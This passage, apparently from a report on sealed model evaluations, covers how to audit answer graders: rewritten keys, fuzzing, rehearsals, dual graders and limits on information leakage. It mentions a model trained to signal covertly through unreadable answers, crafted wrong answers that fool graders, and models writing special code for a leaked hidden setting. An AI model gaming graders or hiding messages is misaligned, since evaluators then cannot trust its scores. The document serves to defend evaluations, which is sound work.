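Even a constant bias that preserves the trend can put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. The parties could instead define the threshold as the score of an agreed reference model on the same questions with the same grader. If the reference model's true score is 50% and f = 14% for both models, its measured score is 43%, and the 55% model's is 47.3%, which is correctly above the threshold. This works only if the grader's error rates are the same for both models' answers. A reference model that follows the format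 more closely than the model under test would set the threshold too high.

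## Testing a grader before the test is sealed

Nobody can read the answers after a sealed test, so the parties have to look for grading errors beforehand. They can do much of this without any model's answers, because a program can generate many correct and wrong answers from each entry in the answer key.

### Rewriting the key

A certified rewrite changes a key in a way whose effect on the meaning is certain. If the key is 1/2, then "2/4", "0.5" and "1/2." with a full stop all have the same value. The grader receives the original as the key and the rewrite as the answer. With g for the key, T for the rewrite and V(g, T(g)) for the verdict, two outcomes prove an error:

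- T preserves the meaning and V rejects, which is a false negative.
- T changes the meaning and V accepts, which is a false positive.

Nobody has to judge the rewritten answers, but whether each one is correct depends on the contract. For example, "2/4" is wrong if the question asks for lowest terms. Changing the sign doesn't produce a wrong answer when the key is 0, and neither does adding 1 when the key is a large estimate. The program should therefore check that each rewrite suits the key.

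The method needs no transcripts, so it can run inside the enclave on the secret key. The key's owner could run it outside the enclave, but the other party would then have to trust the result. State checkers can be tested in a similar way. Abrich edited correct runs and used an independent check of the final state to tell harmless edits from harmful ones. The method also tests repairs to a checker. A copy of WorkArena's checker that kept its record of edits outside the web page no longer missed the extra changes.

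### An audit of four mathematics graders

Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 keys and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders. Most of the keys came from public mathematics datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000 to include enough sets and intervals. Two of the graders were the Math-Verify library, one set to read LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, and the other set to read plain expressions. The table covers the meaning-preserving rewrites that each grader is supposed to handle.

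| Grader | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic checks | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

All of these answers were correct, so a perfect grader would have accepted 100%. The graders' results aren't exactly comparable, because each grader's contract left out different rewrites. Without the generated keys, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two graders switched ranks.

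Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. For example, the grader accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. That share is partly due to Xin's choice of rewrites, since about half of the rewrites for this grader changed only whitespace or punctuation. The grader rejected 37.2% of these, but it also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so removing stray full stops would not be enough for a test with many sets.

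The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of keys and rewrites. Nearly half of these disagreements came from forms that the plain setting isn't meant to read. With scientific notation, for example, one setting accepted every correct answer and the other accepted none. A contract must therefore record the library's settings as well as its name.

The "no verdict" column shows why the parties need to know the coverage. The cascade accepted every correct answer it judged, but it crashed on all 634 rewritten sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. If a report left out the crashes, the cascade would look perfect. If the report counted them as rejections, an engineer might loosen the comparison, which would not help because the fault is in the parser.

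The rewrites that changed the meaning exposed the relative-tolerance fault described earlier. Xin added or subtracted 1 from whole-number keys, and the cascade rejected all 1,081 wrong answers for keys below 10,000 but accepted all 206 for keys of 10,000 or more. The other three graders rejected all of the wrong answers. The cascade's overall false-positive rate of 16.0% depends on the share of large keys in the sample, so an evaluator can run the test on the secret key to measure the rate for that key.

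### Why rewrites don't give a model's error rate

Testing a grader with rewrites can reveal an error, but not how often a model's answers will trigger it. Models don't use all 43 variations equally often, and they also write answers in forms not on the list, such as ordinary words. Xin expects the rejection rate for rewrites to be a lower bound on the rate for real outputs, but this doesn't always hold. Math-Verify rejected 20.1% of Xin's rewrites in its LaTeX setting, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it rejected about 7% of a real model's correct mathematics answers.

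The parties can get a better estimate by weighting the rates:

f ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where fᵢ is the rejection rate for one form of answer and wᵢ is the share of the model's correct answers written in that form. Suppose 2% of the answers have stray punctuation, 5% are sets, and the grader always accepts the rest. With the LaTeX setting's rates, f is 0.02 × 37.2% + 0.05 × 37.5%, or about 2.6%. If half the answers have stray punctuation, f rises to about 20%. The key can't supply these weights, so the parties need some real answers from the model, which they can collect in a rehearsal on public questions.

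### Adding checks one at a time

Fuzzing means feeding a program many awkward inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately faulty graders, generated answers designed to fool them, and then added one check at a time. The table shows how many wrong answers each version still accepted.

| Task | Rule or added check | Wrong answers accepted |
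|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Take the first number in the response | 100 of 120 |
| | Require a final-answer marker | 28 of 120 |
| | Reject contradictory final answers | 28 of 120 |
| | Tighten the numerical tolerance | 0 of 120 |
| JSON commands | Check that the required fields exist | 437 of 500 |
| | Check the name of the tool | 374 of 500 |
| | Check the values in the fields | 187 of 500 |
| | Reject extra fields | 124 of 500 |
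| | Reject duplicate fields | 62 of 500 |
| | Reject text outside the JSON object | 0 of 500 |
| Code | Accept the expected text if the program prints it | 55 of 100 |
| | Require the function to return the value | 26 of 100 |
| | Add hidden tests | 0 of 100 |
| | Check function names, then add a time limit | 0 of 100 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear because Ray designed the attacks around a list of known faults and wrote the strict graders to fix the same faults, so the attacks would not reveal a fault missing from the list. The order of the checks also affects how many answers each one removes. The check for contradictions removed nothing, possibly because the marker requirement had already excluded the contradictory answers.

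The JSON and code sets contained no correct answers, so a grader that rejected everything would also have accepted no wrong answers. In a separate trial of existing software, Ray found a JSON checker that accepted none of 80 wrong answers but had failed to read any of them. In the same trial, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter grader accepted none of them, but its coverage was 76%, against 90% for Math-Verify.

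Attackers can find such faults in a few attempts. With the faulty graders, a random search through Ray's answer templates found a wrong answer that earned the point within two tries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 JSON trials. A developer who has approved the grading code can search a private copy without limit, so the evaluator should fuzz the grader before agreeing to it.

The wrong answers should include near misses. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) warns that conspicuous errors can make a grader look more reliable than it is. Its tests changed one number in an output by between 0.5 and 10 times the tolerance, including 0.99 and 1.01 times. For a key of 250 with a tolerance of 10, those last two changes would give 259.9, which should pass, and 260.1, which should fail. Other tests replaced the whole output with the correct output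 for a different input. The grader gave the wrong verdict in 9 of 1,200 cases.

Test inputs also need variety. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, randomized the numbers in its inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout. As a result, it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

### A rehearsal in six steps

Testing the grading code alone is not enough, because the software around it can also cause errors. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a case from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The τ-bench grader works out the target state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which reads the verdict immediately. Chen's software graded each run a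 second time, when the database already held the reference solution, so it passed agents that had done the task wrongly or not at all.

Replaying the saved actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The four agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points, and the top-ranked agent fell to third. A run in which the agent only said goodbye was enough to expose the fault. The parties should therefore rehearse with the complete setup they will seal.

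The table lists six steps. The middle column shows where researchers have publicly used a step or something close to it, and the last column contains inferences about how to apply it to a sealed test.

| Step | Precedent | Inference for a sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the key against itself and its rewrites | Xin, on public keys | Do this in the enclave on the secret key |
| Grade empty, random and reference answers | Chen; Zhu and colleagues | Repeat this for every secret task |
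| Rehearse on a public twin of the secret set | Trask and colleagues, who allow a mock benchmark | Match the twin's answer types to the secret set |
| Run two graders and count disagreements | Ray; Xin | Have each party write one grader and release only the count |
| Freeze the code, settings and libraries | Xin; Trask and colleagues | Freeze the failure limits too |
| Agree what a high failure count triggers | Chen, who fixed a stopping rule for an experiment | Have the enclave apply the rule before it releases a score |

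Grading the key against itself is a simple check that can catch grader errors. Xin cites a report that one standard setup accepted only about 94% of its own keys. At that rate, about 12 questions on a 200-question test would be impossible to get right.

A grader should fail empty and random answers and pass reference answers. Chen also requires it to accept an alternative spelling of a correct answer. To test such checks, Chen put deliberate faults into three graders. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved differently from the original. They missed the same fault in all three graders. This fault hid the grader's internal errors, so the check that should have caught it recorded "not applicable". The parties should treat a "not applicable" result as a failure until someone explains it.

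A public twin has the same instructions, answer types and difficulty as the secret set but different questions. Both parties can read the model's answers to it, mark them by hand and see which forms the answers take. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the results of such pilots for odd patterns. If models fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only hard ones, those tasks may have a shortcut.

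The size of the twin limits what the parties can learn about the grader. If the grader accepts 100 independent correct answers, its false-negative rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, because 0.97^100 is about 5%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 correct answers, all accepted.

The twin also must not reveal what varies in the secret questions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had models improve programs for graphics chips using feedback on some settings, but kept one setting hidden. Sixteen of the 53 improvements did not carry over to the hidden setting. Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed that setting, and some models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the experiment, the special code disappeared.

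### What two graders can show

When two graders disagree about an answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on D answers and are both wrong on another B answers, their combined number of errors is

D + 2B

The parties can count D inside the enclave but not B, so D is the minimum. Suppose two graders accept the same 90 of 200 answers and disagree on 12 others. If they are right whenever they agree, the true score is between 45% and 51%. That range includes a 50% threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

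The method is weak if both graders make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Two code graders that use the same parser can likewise share its errors. It is better if each side's engineers write their own grader from the contract, use a different parser, and don't see the other side's code until both graders are finished.

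A missing verdict from either grader should also count as a disagreement. In Xin's audit, the string normalizer and the cascade disagreed on 0.4% of the rewrites that both graded, about 110 cases. But the normalizer had wrongly rejected almost 1,400 rewrites, and the cascade had crashed on most of them. Counting only cases with two verdicts would have missed more than nine-tenths of the normalizer's errors.

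### Freezing the setup

After the rehearsal, the parties fix the hash of the grader, its settings and every library, so that attestation covers them all. Trask and colleagues note that a party can leave rebuilding the software to an auditor. A single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing the mismatch.

Anything outside the enclave can still change. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, acknowledges that its setup was not frozen because an online service changed its list of tools during the run. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. A sealed test should use local copies of the websites and services it needs. If anyone finds a fault after the freeze, the parties should fix it and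 repeat the whole rehearsal, since a repair can introduce new errors.

The parties could also prepare for faults found after the real test. Hugging Face was able to re-evaluate every model on its leaderboard, and Chen was able to correct the τ-bench scores because the agents' actions were on file. Neither kind of correction is possible if the enclave destroys everything. The enclave could instead save encrypted answers, with each party holding half of the key. A second enclave could then regrade them with corrected code, but only if both parties agreed. This suggestion is an inference and is not part of the design by Trask and colleagues.

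### How much the diagnostics reveal

Failure counts help the parties trust a score, but every released number discloses something about the secret questions or the model. Information theory limits how much it can disclose. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) gives the example of a login program with four equally likely passwords. At first, an attacker has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the password. After trying one and seeing whether it worked, the attacker's best guess is right half the time on average. This doubling is a leak of one bit.

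More generally, a result with N possible values can multiply the chance of guessing a secret by at most N, so it leaks at most log₂ N bits. A count of unreadable answers on a 200-question test has 201 possible values (0 to 200), so it leaks at most log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits. Separate flags for each question have 2^200 possible combinations and can leak up to 200 bits.

| What the enclave releases for 200 questions | Possible values | Largest leak |
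|---|---|---|
| Whether the unreadable answers exceed an agreed limit | 2 | 1 bit |
| The number of unreadable answers | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| The numbers of correct and unreadable answers | 20,301 | 14.3 bits |
| Whether each answer was readable | 2^200 | 200 bits |
| Whether each answer was correct, wrong or unreadable | 3^200 | 317 bits |

An ordinary run leaks less than the maximum. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being unreadable, the count carries about 3 bits on average and the separate flags about 28. But the parties should plan for the maximum, because a developer could train a model to send a message by making its answer unreadable whenever a question mentions a certain subject. The developer could then identify those questions from the separate flags, but could learn only how many there were from the total.

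A single score can leak much more if it isn't a simple count. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows that one exact log-loss score, which measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities, can reveal every hidden label to someone who chose the predictions for that purpose. More simply, if a test's questions are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on, the total reveals exactly which ones were answered correctly. Questions should therefore have equal weight, and the enclave should round any score calculated from probabilities.

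Leaks also add up over repeated tests. Ten runs could release up to 77 bits through the count of unreadable answers alone. By 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants had adapted to them. Gallego gives a formula for this risk. If a developer has received k bits of feedback on N questions, the margin of error needed to guarantee a score grows in proportion to

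√((k + ln(1/β)) / N)

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 200 questions and β = 5%, going from 7.7 to 77 bits makes the margin about 2.7 times as wide.

### What each side would object to

The key's owner could object that a public twin shows the developer what to train on. This is a real drawback, though a model that learns the answer format from the twin will also trigger fewer false negatives. The owner could also object to releasing detailed results from the rewrites, because they reveal information about the key. With the cascade that Xin tested, the number of off-by-one answers accepted would show how many whole-number keys are 10,000 or more. The enclave could instead send the details to the owner and send the developer only one bit, indicating whether every rewrite passed.

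The model's owner worries that testing the grader on rewrites of the key can't detect a wrong key. If the key gives 7 and the right answer is 8, the grader will accept every rewrite of 7 and the error will go unnoticed. An independent expert could check a sample of the keys under a confidentiality agreement. The owner could also object to giving the evaluator a flag for each question rather than only a total, since the flags would show where the model is weak.

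Both parties could try to exploit the rule for high failure counts. An evaluator who may repeat the test after seeing a low score gets a second chance at a high one. The enclave can prevent this by checking the failure count first and withholding all scores if it is over the limit. If breaking the answer format cancels the test, a developer can do so to avoid a bad result.

The rehearsal helps the parties set that limit. If 2% of the answers to the twin were unreadable, a limit of 10 in 200 would cancel only about one normal run in 400. If the rate rose to 10%, the same limit would cancel about 99% of runs.

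The contract can deal with the second problem by assigning responsibility by cause. The enclave grades the reference answers alongside the model's, as it can in a coding test. If the reference answers fail, the grader or the key is at fault, and the evaluator should pay for a new test. If they pass but the model's answers are unreadable, and the same model followed the format on the twin, any restriction should apply until the model completes a valid run.
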